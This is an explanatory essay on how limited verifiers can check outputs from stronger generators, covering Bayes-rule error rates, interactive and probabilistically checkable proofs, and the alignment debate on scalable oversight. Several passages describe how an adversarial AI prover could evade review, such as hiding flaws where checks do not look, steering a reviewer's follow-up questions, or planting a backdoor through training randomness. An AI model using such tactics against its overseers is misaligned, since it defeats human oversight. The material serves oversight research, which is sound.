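# When a limited verifier can tell correct outputs from plausible wrong ones

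## What it means to separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones

Verification means deciding whether to accept an answer that someone or something else has produced. Researchers call the source of the answer the generator, and the person, program or model that accepts or rejects it the verifier. A verifier can be a teacher marking an exam, a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, or an AI model grading another model's work. A generator that also argues for its answer, or takes questions about it, is called a prover. Verification needs much theory because verifiers usually can't look up the truth, and a capable generator produces wrong answers that read very much like right ones.

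Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser has the records of speakers and rooms. Suppose a speaker named Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Comparing those two entries is enough to reject the schedule. Accepting a schedule is harder because spot checks can miss a conflict. If the schedule has to meet J separate requirements and breaks only one, an organiser who checks a requirement at random finds the conflict with probability 1/J. With 200 requirements and one conflict, fifty random checks (repeats allowed) still miss it about 78% of the time.

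### What a verifier runs short of

A bounded verifier lacks something that would settle the question outright. Sometimes they lack computation, because redoing the work would take longer than anyone has, but often they lack attention. Zhang and colleagues model a person whose reliability on each check depends on effort, mental load and expertise, and whose fatigue limits the number of rounds of questioning. In their model, a review that runs out of rounds ends in rejection. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar requirement, that the verifier confirm valid responses and spot errors before fatigue sets in. An editor who reads a manuscript once and gives one verdict on the whole makes a one-shot check, and has less information than an editor who can ask follow-up questions.

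Some answers also depend on facts that cannot be computed, such as whether Lee minds speaking twice before lunch. An oracle is a source the verifier can consult for such facts, like a human judgment or an outside database. Each consultation uses resources, so the verifier gets only a few.

A verifier can also lack the knowledge it needs, and help from the generator does not always make up for that. Zhang and colleagues cite fact-checking experiments in which an LLM's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

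A verifier usually has no answer key. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning without showing them the right answers. The models tended to solve each problem themselves and compare. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, and in the hard set, 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake of this kind. Preparing a key or tests in advance can help. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a competition problem is trivial to mark once somebody has written an answer key, and that a good set of test cases does much the same for code.

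### Error rates and what an acceptance is worth

A verifier's false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Someone using an accepted answer wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of correct answers among those submitted for checking.

If 50 of 1,000 answers to a hard question are correct, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept 45 of the 50 correct answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, about 32%, are correct, even though the verifier judges 90% of both correct and wrong answers accurately.

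The general formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes p for the base rate, β for the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (one minus the false-rejection rate) and α for the false-pass rate. Then

share of accepted answers that are correct = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

The same rule is easier to use in odds. Before checking, the odds that an answer is correct are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance, β/α, is how many times more likely the verifier is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Here it is 9, and multiplying gives odds of 9 to 19, the same 32% as before. If the ratio is 1, the verdict carries no information. If the false-pass rate is zero, the ratio is infinite, and an accepted answer is certain to be correct whatever the base rate was.

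When correct answers are rare, reducing false passes raises the share of correct answers among those accepted much more than reducing false rejections does. In the example, halving the false-rejection rate from 10% to 5% raises that share from 32% to 33%, while halving the false-pass rate raises it to 49%. Adding a second verifier with the original error rates would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the share to 81%, but only if, as Aksu's theorem requires, the two verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. If both verifiers accept exactly the same wrong answers and reject the same correct ones, the share stays at 32%.

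### Why the errors that remain are harder to see

The false-pass rate depends heavily on which model produced the wrong answers, although the calculation treats it as a property of the verifier alone. Zhou and colleagues gave the same verifier, the language model Qwen2.5-72B, wrong solutions to mathematics problems from generators of different strength. Its false-pass rate was 32% on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 83% on those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the verifier had accepted every correct solution, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance would have dropped from about 3 to 1.2, making an acceptance almost no evidence that a solution was correct.

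Problem difficulty is probably not the main reason that verifiers miss more of the errors made by strong generators. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems where each had produced at least one wrong answer, and found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions to it. They attribute the difference to the kinds of errors generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves and make surface mistakes, while a strong one misses a case early on and then reasons consistently from that mistake, so its solution is coherent. The models in the study are now old and the rejection rates will have changed, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those particular models.

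A generator that checks its own work produces the same effect. Suppose 100 errors consist of 80 slips and 20 misconceptions, and that a reread catches 95% of the slips and 10% of the misconceptions. Of the 22 errors left, 18 are misconceptions. A verifier with the same strengths and weaknesses would have passed 22% of the original errors, but it passes about 75% of the remaining ones, so the work has improved while the verifier has become much worse at finding its errors. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encounter this problem in *Mind the Gap* when they define the generation-verification gap, the improvement in a generator's results from favouring the answers that a verifier scores highly. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are likely to be so subtle that only a very strong verifier could catch them.

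### Reliability on average and reliability against any prover

All these rates are averages over some collection of answers. A model's average accuracy gives no guarantee for any fixed input, as Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. The problem is worse for a verifier, because the source of the answers may be able to choose which errors to make.

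Suppose an organiser checks only the first day of a four-day conference, but does so without error. If every bad schedule has one conflict and the conflicts fall evenly over the days, the organiser catches a quarter of the bad schedules. If a scheduler puts every conflict on the fourth day, the organiser catches none. The false-pass rate rises from 75% to 100%, although the verifier is the same. The organiser can avoid this weakness by drawing requirements at random from a complete list after the schedule is final. Each draw then catches a bad schedule with probability at least 1/J, where J is the number of requirements on the list. This lower bound may be small, but it holds for any scheduler.

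Computer scientists call these guarantees soundness and completeness. Soundness limits the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Completeness sets a minimum probability that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover defends it honestly. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines the corresponding errors, and counts a soundness error even when the prover has chosen its strategy adversarially. A system can combine a guarantee for every case with performance that holds only on average. In the scheme of *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, the trained model proves its answers correct for most inputs, while the verifier's soundness holds for every input and against every model that tries to prove a wrong output correct.

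Zhang and colleagues note that language models acting as judges agree well with human preferences overall, but also favour answers for their position, for their length, or because the judge wrote them. A verifier can have a high average score and still be fooled nearly every time by a particular trick. Any process that tries many answers and keeps the ones a verifier accepts will tend to find such tricks, even if nobody intends to deceive it.

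### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about limited verifiers rests on the common-sense idea that checking an answer is easier than coming up with it. Factoring is the standard example. As Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. The pair of primes is a short certificate, a small piece of evidence that settles the question by a quick mechanical test. A completed sudoku grid, an example from Wei, works the same way. But Wei also lists cases where the advantage disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of bison and broccoli takes years, even though proposing it takes seconds.

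Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the principle holds across most of life, from watching sport to buying phones. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 in total, but separate committees agree on 77% of decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62% of the time, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

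John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued against the generalisation that checking is easier than producing in a forum post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that the intuition comes from thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, but this supports only the claim that checking is easier than producing where checking is easy. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. In the comments, he traced the difficulty to claims that cover all inputs. For example, "This program is secure" is a claim about everything an attacker might type into it, so a verifier cannot settle it with a few trial runs.

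How hard an answer is to check depends a good deal on what comes with it. Several commenters objected that the example leaves out half of the answer, because someone who writes a program that stops usually knows why it stops and could supply the reason along with the program. Another commenter returned to factoring, where a person given only the product of two primes will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can do so easily if also given the primes.

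Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, argued that a person who asks for a program that stops and receives one they can't understand can send it back and ask for something plainer. This verifier accepts a high false-rejection rate in return for a low false-pass rate, which is often worthwhile when new answers are easy to get. Wentworth replied that this approach fails against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem plain but aren't. Leike concedes much of this in his essay. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would pass the code. Leike adds that if the reviewer isn't allowed to run the code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

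Christiano's better argument, to my reading of the exchange's logic the one that survives, is about dividing the labour.

He granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but said that a correct claim that it has one is quite easy to confirm, if only because the person making the claim can prove it by breaking in. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay readers could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike likewise argues that judging a bug that a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. One AI system could then look for flaws in another's work, and the human would only have to judge the reports.

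Wentworth doubted the evidence because people would rarely collect examples of flaws they fail to recognise even when shown them. Christiano answered that one can look at cases where the facts eventually come out, as they do when somebody runs the code. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth instead emphasised faults that nobody thinks to look for, such as a desk and screen that hold the neck at a bad angle and cause pain only hours later. He argued that delegating work is unsafe if the outcome depends on even one property that is hard to check. A commenter replied that this shows checking is hard, which nobody had denied. A buyer who misses the fault in the desk would not find it easier to build a better one.

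Neither side's examples close the gap between confirming a flaw and establishing that there are none. A verifier can confirm and repair one reported flaw after another without showing that the program is secure. But it can again use a likelihood ratio to assess how strongly an empty report supports security. If a critic finds a hole in 60% of insecure programs and never reports one that isn't there, an empty report is 2.5 times as likely for a secure program as for an insecure one, and raises a 50% probability of security to about 71%. If someone designs holes to escape that critic, the ratio can fall to 1, in which case an empty report is no evidence of security.

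## Theorems on questioning an untrusted prover in small steps

A critic may find nothing wrong with a program only because somebody hid the flaws where the critic doesn't look. An interactive proof avoids this problem by making the questions unpredictable. A verifier, which is a fast algorithm that can toss coins, questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. Under the definition in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2025), the verifier must always accept a true claim from an honest prover (perfect completeness) and may accept a false claim at most half the time, whatever the prover does (soundness). Ten repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 1/1024.

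### Why random questions help

Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009) gives the example of a blind wine tasting. A taster claims that an expensive wine tastes different from a cheap one. A friend who can't taste any difference pours one of the two at random, out of sight, and asks which it is. If the wines taste the same, the taster can only guess, and the probability of ten right answers in a row is 1/1024. If the taster keeps getting it right, the friend has good reason to believe there is a difference, even without being able to taste it.

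Goldreich gives a mathematical version with two systems of equations, where the question is whether renaming the variables and reordering the equations can turn one system into the other. If it can, the renaming is a short written proof. If it can't, nobody knows a short written proof that works in general, but the verifier can check the claim by questioning the prover. The verifier secretly picks one of the systems, scrambles its variable names and equation order, and asks the prover which system it was. If the two systems do match, their scrambled copies are indistinguishable, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess.

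Interaction helps only if the verifier uses randomness. Otherwise, the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, as an ordinary written proof. With randomness, interaction can help a great deal. Goldreich notes that wherever short written proofs exist for one kind of claim, such as that a system of equations has an integer solution, interactive proofs exist for the opposite claim, that it has none. So a weak verifier can, in principle, go beyond confirming a flaw and become confident that there are none, even when checking directly would take an enormous but finite search. This doesn't extend to questions with no algorithmic answer, such as whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

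These protocols can require a great deal of computation from the prover. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, writes that a phone could in theory monitor an untrusted supercomputer, but that naive implementations would have taken the prover trillions of years even for short computations. The prover's work has since fallen enough for practical use, mainly in cryptography. Many of the practical systems are what Thaler calls arguments, in which convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but take an exorbitant amount of computation to find.

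### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Some random checks are simple enough to do by hand. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B, without multiplying A by B. The verifier draws a vector t whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, computes Bt and then A(Bt), and compares the result with Ct. If C = AB, the two always agree.

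Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). A prover claims that it is (4, 6) and (10, 13), with one wrong entry. The verifier can draw four vectors:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fail |

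Half of the vectors expose the error, and at least half expose any wrong product, whatever its size. Suppose C is wrong in row j, column k, and fix every coordinate of t except the k-th. Switching that coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in row j by a nonzero amount, so the discrepancy can't be zero both times, and at least one of the two vectors exposes the error. A single random vector therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and ten independent vectors all miss it with probability at most 1/1024.

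For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, schoolbook multiplication takes about a billion steps, counting a multiplication and an addition together as one step. Checking with one random vector takes about three million steps, so checking with ten takes 3% of the work of multiplying. The prover has to hand over C before the verifier draws t, because a prover who knew in the small example that t would be (1, 0) could put any errors in the second column without being caught.

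### How many of the possible checks an error fails

Freivalds' check does much better than spot-checking the entries of C, for a reason that applies to verification generally. Checking ten vectors takes thirty million steps. In that many steps, the verifier could instead compute 30,000 of the million entries of AB and compare them with C, but it would miss a single wrong entry 97% of the time. Only one of the million possible entry checks would reveal that error, while at least half of the possible vector checks would.

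If an error fails a fraction ρ of the possible checks, then n independent random checks all miss it with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, a verifier needs five checks when ρ is 1/2 and 299 when ρ is 1/100. The worst case is a schedule with J requirements and one conflict, where ρ = 1/J. Even without repeats, a verifier must check 95 of 100 requirements to find a single conflict with probability 95%, so random sampling saves almost nothing over checking them all.

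Written arguments usually resemble the schedule more than the matrix product. Sudan points to the trick proofs that 1 = 2, which go wrong in a single well-hidden step. He also describes a standard way to translate any mathematical claim, with a limit on its proof's length, into a long list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables. Anyone can confirm an error by reading three bits, but finding the error can be hard. Some lists have no solution but do have an assignment that breaks only one condition, so checking one of the n conditions at random finds the error with probability about 1/n.

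### Spreading an error through a rewritten proof

Quanta Magazine (2022) compares this problem to a restaurant bill. Checking the total normally means adding up every line, but six computer scientists proved in 1992 that any bill, or the record of any computation, can be rewritten so that a few queries are enough to check it. They called the rewritten form a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP.

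*A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) states the result for the problem of deciding whether a network of n points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ. The verifier runs in polynomial time, tosses a number of coins proportional to log n, and reads a constant number of bits of the proof, however large n is. If a colouring exists, some proof convinces the verifier with certainty. If none exists, the verifier rejects every purported proof with at least some fixed positive probability. Goldreich reports a version of the theorem in which reading three bits is enough to reject a false claim with probability 0.49. Ten independent repetitions, which read thirty bits in all, would then accept a false claim about 0.1% of the time.

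PCPs use polynomials to make an error in one line show up almost everywhere. Copying the line many times wouldn't work, as Arora remarks in *How NP Got a New Definition*, because a cheating prover would leave the bad line out of the copies. Take the message 1, 2, 3 and treat it as the values of a polynomial at x = 0, 1 and 2, using arithmetic modulo 101, where numbers wrap round after 100. The polynomial is x + 1, and the encoded message lists its values at all 101 points. If the message changes to 1, 2, 4, a different polynomial, of degree 2, fits the values. The difference between the two polynomials also has degree 2, so it is zero at no more than two points, here x = 0 and x = 1. The encodings therefore differ at the other 99 points, although the messages differ in only one place out of three. Amireddy and colleagues use polynomials in many variables, for which a similar rule holds. Two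 different polynomials of degree at most d, over a number system with q elements, agree on at most a fraction d/q of all points.

A dishonest prover could fill the table with whatever values suit each likely question, instead of the values of a polynomial. To guard against this, the verifier asks for a second table, which gives a one-variable polynomial for every straight line through the space of points. It picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks that the two tables agree there. If this test rejects with only a small probability δ, the main table differs from some low-degree polynomial in at most a fraction 4δ of its entries. That polynomial could still encode a bad colouring, so the prover must also supply another polynomial as a certificate that no linked points share a colour. The verifier checks this certificate by testing an equation between polynomials at a random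 point, since a false equation fails at nearly every point. A last layer of encoding turns the table entries into bits, so that the verifier only has to read a few of them.

There is little doubt about the theorem, which already had several proofs before a computer checked a Lean version of the one by Amireddy and colleagues. It is harder to use, partly because the proofs it requires can be very long. Sudan optimistically estimated that one construction, in which the verifier reads three bits, would turn an ordinary proof of length n into one of length n¹⁰⁶. Later constructions reduced the length to slightly more than n but require the verifier to read more bits. Arora also warns that the original proof has to be in a formal logical system. An essay or a legal opinion has no such encoding, so someone who samples a few of its sentences could miss a single bad one.

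### When the verifier also makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the verifier carries out each check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, since comparing two numbers is trivial for an algorithm but a tired person can get it wrong. In their model, a person reviews a fixed claim over at most T rounds. In each round the person picks a check, an LLM supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. Some questions may only ask for clarification, and these use up rounds without counting as evidence. For the rounds that do count, the model needs three bounds:

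- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check.
- c is the lowest probability that the person executes the check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest LLM, defending a true claim, gives a truthful response that is good enough to pass.

A false claim fails a round if the person executes the check correctly and the check exposes the claim, which has probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most

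q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This is a pessimistic figure because it counts every botched check as a pass.

The person keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, so passing a check that false claims rarely pass raises the value more. The person accepts the claim as soon as the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false-acceptance probability they will tolerate. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. They reject the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out first.

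Theorem 1, the soundness result, shows that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the LLM's strategy. The proof treats the evidence value like a gambler's money. On a false claim, a value of M rises to M/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never grows. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are at best fair has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20. This bound follows from a standard result called Ville's inequality.

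Theorem 2 is the completeness result. If K rounds of passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, and K fits within the budget T, then the person accepts a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

This holds because if every response is adequate and the person executes every check correctly, every check passes and the review ends in acceptance. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, but the bounds have to hold after every possible history, which can be just as demanding. For example, a reviewer who misunderstands time zones in round one will probably misunderstand them in round two, so c for the second round has to allow for that.

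Freivalds' check illustrates the tradeoff between the theorems, since each added round makes accepting a false claim less likely but gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. With perfect execution, q̄ is 1/2, and five passes raise the evidence value to 32, above the threshold of 20. If the person executes each check correctly only 90% of the time, q̄ rises to 0.55 and the review needs six passes. This limits false acceptance to 2.8%, but even with a perfect LLM, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. If c rises to 99%, five rounds are enough, with false acceptance below 3.3% and true acceptance above 95%. A rule that allowed an occasional failed check would accept more true claims, but each pass would have to count for less, so the review would need more rounds.

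The soundness target thus sets the minimum number of rounds, and the completeness target sets the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' numerical examples, with q = 0.2, a perfect LLM, and execution reliability that starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a round, any length from two to eleven rounds keeps false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%. With less reliable checks, there may be no length that meets both targets. If total effort is fixed, the range narrows further, because each extra round leaves less attention for the others.

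Even a certified review doesn't make δ the probability that an accepted claim is false, because that also depends on the base rate.

### Five small checks against one complete check

A person could also check the whole answer at once. This one-shot check may expose every error if the person does it properly, but they may not. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3 gives conditions under which the bounds guarantee that a series of local checks meets both error targets, while a one-shot check with the same total effort misses at least one.

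Their example uses 20 × 20 matrices with arithmetic modulo 101. The targets are at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. Both reviewers have 120 units of effort and the same calculating tool. The one-shot reviewer multiplies the matrices outright, while the local reviewer runs five of Freivalds' checks with 24 units each. The LLM's responses are adequate at least 99% of the time.

| Design | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least | Meets both targets |
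|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Five is the only number of checks that works here. With four, the bound on false acceptance is still about 6.5%, and with six, true acceptance falls below 90%. Each small check has to be about 98.9% reliable, where the large one would need only 95%, because a true claim has to pass all five.

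The result depends on assumed mental loads. In the model, the probability of doing a check correctly falls exponentially with its load, and Zhang and colleagues assign a load of 0.20 to the full multiplication and at most 0.014 to each small check. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10 instead, it would meet both targets, with 3.4% false acceptance and 96.6% true acceptance, and its true acceptance rate would be higher than that of the five small checks. Nobody has measured these loads in people. The one-shot bound is also pessimistic because it counts every botched multiplication as an acceptance when the prover's product is wrong. A botched result would rarely match the prover's wrong matrix, so the reviewer would usually still reject it. The proposition compares guaranteed bounds, and the actual error rates could rank the two designs the other way.

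Some evidence suggests that splitting an argument into steps doesn't automatically make it easy to judge. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### A schedule with 100 requirements

The same method fails on the conference schedule. Ten sessions give 100 requirements: one availability check for each session, and a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the schedule has a single conflict, a random draw selects it with probability 1/100, and a reviewer who executes checks correctly 90% of the time catches it with probability 0.009. Each passed check multiplies the evidence value by only about 1.009, so reaching the threshold of 20 takes 332 passes. With a budget of 20 rounds,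 the reviewer rejects every schedule, even good ones. A larger budget would not help, because at 90% reliability a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing 332 checks is practically zero.

Letting the reviewer follow up suspicious answers is sensible, but it weakens the guarantee further. The LLM's answers influence the follow-up questions and could steer them away from the conflict, so the theorem doesn't count those questions toward the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues address this by mixing in random draws at a fixed rate. If a fifth of the questions are random draws from the full list, the required number of passes rises to 1,663. The number is so high because the error's density is low, and a conversation doesn't raise it. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would settle the matter.

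### What each application has to supply

The theorems assume their bounds, including the false-pass bound q, which must hold whatever the prover says. A random draw from a complete list of requirements provides such a bound if the reviewer writes the list before the conversation starts and checks against fixed records. Freivalds' check and exact external checkers, such as programs that verify formal proofs, also provide one. A language model that grades well on average does not, because a prover may find the cases it gets wrong.

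The execution bound c is harder to justify because it must hold even when the LLM's answers are all accurate but arranged so that the person is more likely to misread them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is no evidence for such a bound. Soundness does not depend on the LLM being honest, but completeness requires a value of a that the deployed model achieves. Zhang and colleagues used language models in both roles in their trials, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out the checks.

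The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If an LLM revises a rejected answer, the new answer gets a new review with its own chance of error. If twenty false answers each have an independent 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 64% chance that at least one is accepted. The claim must also have a definite truth value, and the evidence must be available. The theorems therefore don't cover matters of taste or claims about how a program behaves on every input, and computations that consult an oracle need different protocols. Where the theorems do apply, they establish only that the schedule fits the records. If the records list the wrong day for Lee's arrival, even a perfect review will approve a schedule that doesn't work.

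## Theorems on checking work that depends on human judgment or outside data

The interactive proofs described so far check computations that a verifier with enough time could do alone. Much of the work people want checked also depends on human judgment, or on records that only an outside source holds. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage has to be correct, and a human expert decides what counts as correct. Paying the expert to read the whole contract for one training example would be far too expensive, so the verifier can use only a few of the expert's judgments.

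Computer scientists model the expert as an oracle and the review as an oracle-aided computation, which combines ordinary steps, such as counting verdicts, with steps that ask the oracle a question and use its answer. The prover and the verifier can both consult the oracle, but neither can see how it reaches its answers. Later questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, if the oracle finds a liability clause unusual, the review may then have to ask about the insurance clause too.

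### Why the classical proofs stop working

Classical interactive proofs replace logic with arithmetic. "Both x and y are true" becomes the product xy, which is 1 only if x and y are both 1. The product is also defined for other numbers, so the verifier can test the computation at random values such as x = 57 and y = 12, which will very likely expose a false claim. An expert's judgment doesn't extend in this way, because the expert judges clauses, which a computer can store as strings of zeros and ones, and no clause corresponds to a string that contains 57 and 12.

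A theorem relativizes if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Researchers showed in the 1990s that the main theorem on interactive proofs does not relativize. Debate, in which a second prover argues against the first, restores the general result, but only if one of the two provers is truthful. Chen and colleagues studied what a verifier can do with a single prover that may be lying.

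### When one answer decides the outcome

For some computations, a verifier that makes few queries can do almost nothing to check the result. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) for the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random and independent. In a simplified version of their hard case, which uses parity, the computation makes 10,000 yes-or-no queries and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so changing any one answer changes the result.

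Suppose the number of yeses is even and a dishonest prover claims that it is odd. The prover picks one question at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves as an honest prover would if that answer were real. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the oracle that question. A verifier that makes 500 queries asks it at most 5% of the time, so if the verifier always accepts honest proofs, it accepts this false one at least 95% of the time.

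Longer proofs and more rounds of interaction don't help, because the cheating prover sends the same messages an honest prover would have sent. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, since cheating this way takes little more work than giving an honest proof. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every computation and every oracle, so a protocol may still be able to exploit a known regularity in the computation or the oracle.

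### Tasks that tolerate some false answers

Chen and colleagues require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A false answer early on can lead to different questions later, so the definition counts only answers that are false for the questions actually asked.

To get a false result past the verifier, the prover then has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and a random sample will probably include one of them. For a review with 10,000 judgments, the number of random checks needed to catch a cheat with 95% probability depends heavily on how many false answers it takes to change the output:

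| False answers needed to change the output | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| more than 500 (5%) | about 60 |

At the 5% level, about 60 checks would be enough even for a review with a million judgments. These figures omit the protocol's overhead from fixing the prover's answers in advance and confirming that they lead to the claimed result.

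### Fixing the answers before the checks

The verifier doesn't hold the list of questions and answers. If it simply asked the prover for a few entries, the prover could make up suitable ones on the spot. The simplest protocol by Chen and colleagues prevents this in three steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole task, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. The prover can later reveal any single entry, but cannot change it without the verifier noticing.
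2. The prover shows that it has a record with this fingerprint and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. With the answers written down, this is an ordinary computation, and existing proof systems can handle it.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

For ε = 5%, this means 40 checks. If more than 5% of the answers in a record are false, the checks miss this at most 13% of the time. The fingerprint is only secure against provers with limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two records with the same fingerprint.

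Against unlimited provers, Chen and colleagues use checksums. These are weaker because many records share a checksum, but two different records never share one if both are close to the same original. The verifier tests that the prover's record is close to the true one. Only one such record matches the checksum, so the prover must be using that one. If questions depend on earlier answers, the prover sends a checksum for each level of questions at the start. The verifier then works backwards from the last level, checking that each level's questions follow from the earlier answers.

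The number of oracle queries the verifier makes depends on the setting. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ, and d is the number of levels of questions. The query counts omit constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Provers covered | Verifier's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust task, questions independent of earlier answers | Any | σ/ε |
| Robust task, questions may depend on earlier answers | Any | σd/ε |
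| Robust task, questions of either kind | Limited computing power | 1/ε |
| Any task, low-degree oracle | Limited computing power | 1 |

With ε = 5%, σ = 10 and five levels of questions (d = 5), σ/ε is 200 and σd/ε is 1,000. On a review with 10,000 judgments, the omitted factors could easily eliminate the remaining saving. The protocol that makes about 1/ε queries only guarantees a false-acceptance probability of at most one half, so the verifier must repeat it to lower the error.

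All these protocols assume that an honest prover knows the oracle's answers. If people have to give the prover all 10,000 judgments, the verifier's small number of queries doesn't save much human work. A model could predict the experts' judgments instead, but it would sometimes be wrong. If its predictions match theirs 99% of the time, all 59 checks (rounded earlier to "about 60") succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%. The verifier would reject an honest prover nearly half the time, even though errors in 1% of the answers could not have changed the output. A more lenient rule that allows up to four mismatches in 181 checks would accept an honest prover about 96% of the time, and would still catch a record with more than 5% false answers 95% of the time.

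### Oracles that follow a polynomial

Chen and colleagues' other approach allows any computation, even parity, but requires the oracle's answers to be the values of a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. If every answer is right, F(z) equals the oracle's answer to G(z) at every point z. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the oracle about G(u), and compares the reply with F(u). If even one recorded answer is false, F(z) and the oracle's answer to G(z) are different polynomials that agree at very few points, so a single query almost always reveals the error.

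A standard construction extends any database to a low-degree polynomial. The verifier will usually query a point that isn't one of the original records, so somebody has to compute the value there, which generally requires using every record in the database. A trusted database owner could do this, but a human expert could not, for the same reason that classical proofs fail. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

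### Which tasks are robust

Spot checks work poorly for the contract. If it is acceptable only when all 10,000 judgments are favourable, a prover can hide a single bad passage with one false answer. The verifier could instead check a weaker claim, such as that at least 95% of the judgments are favourable, but one bad clause could still lose the client a lawsuit.

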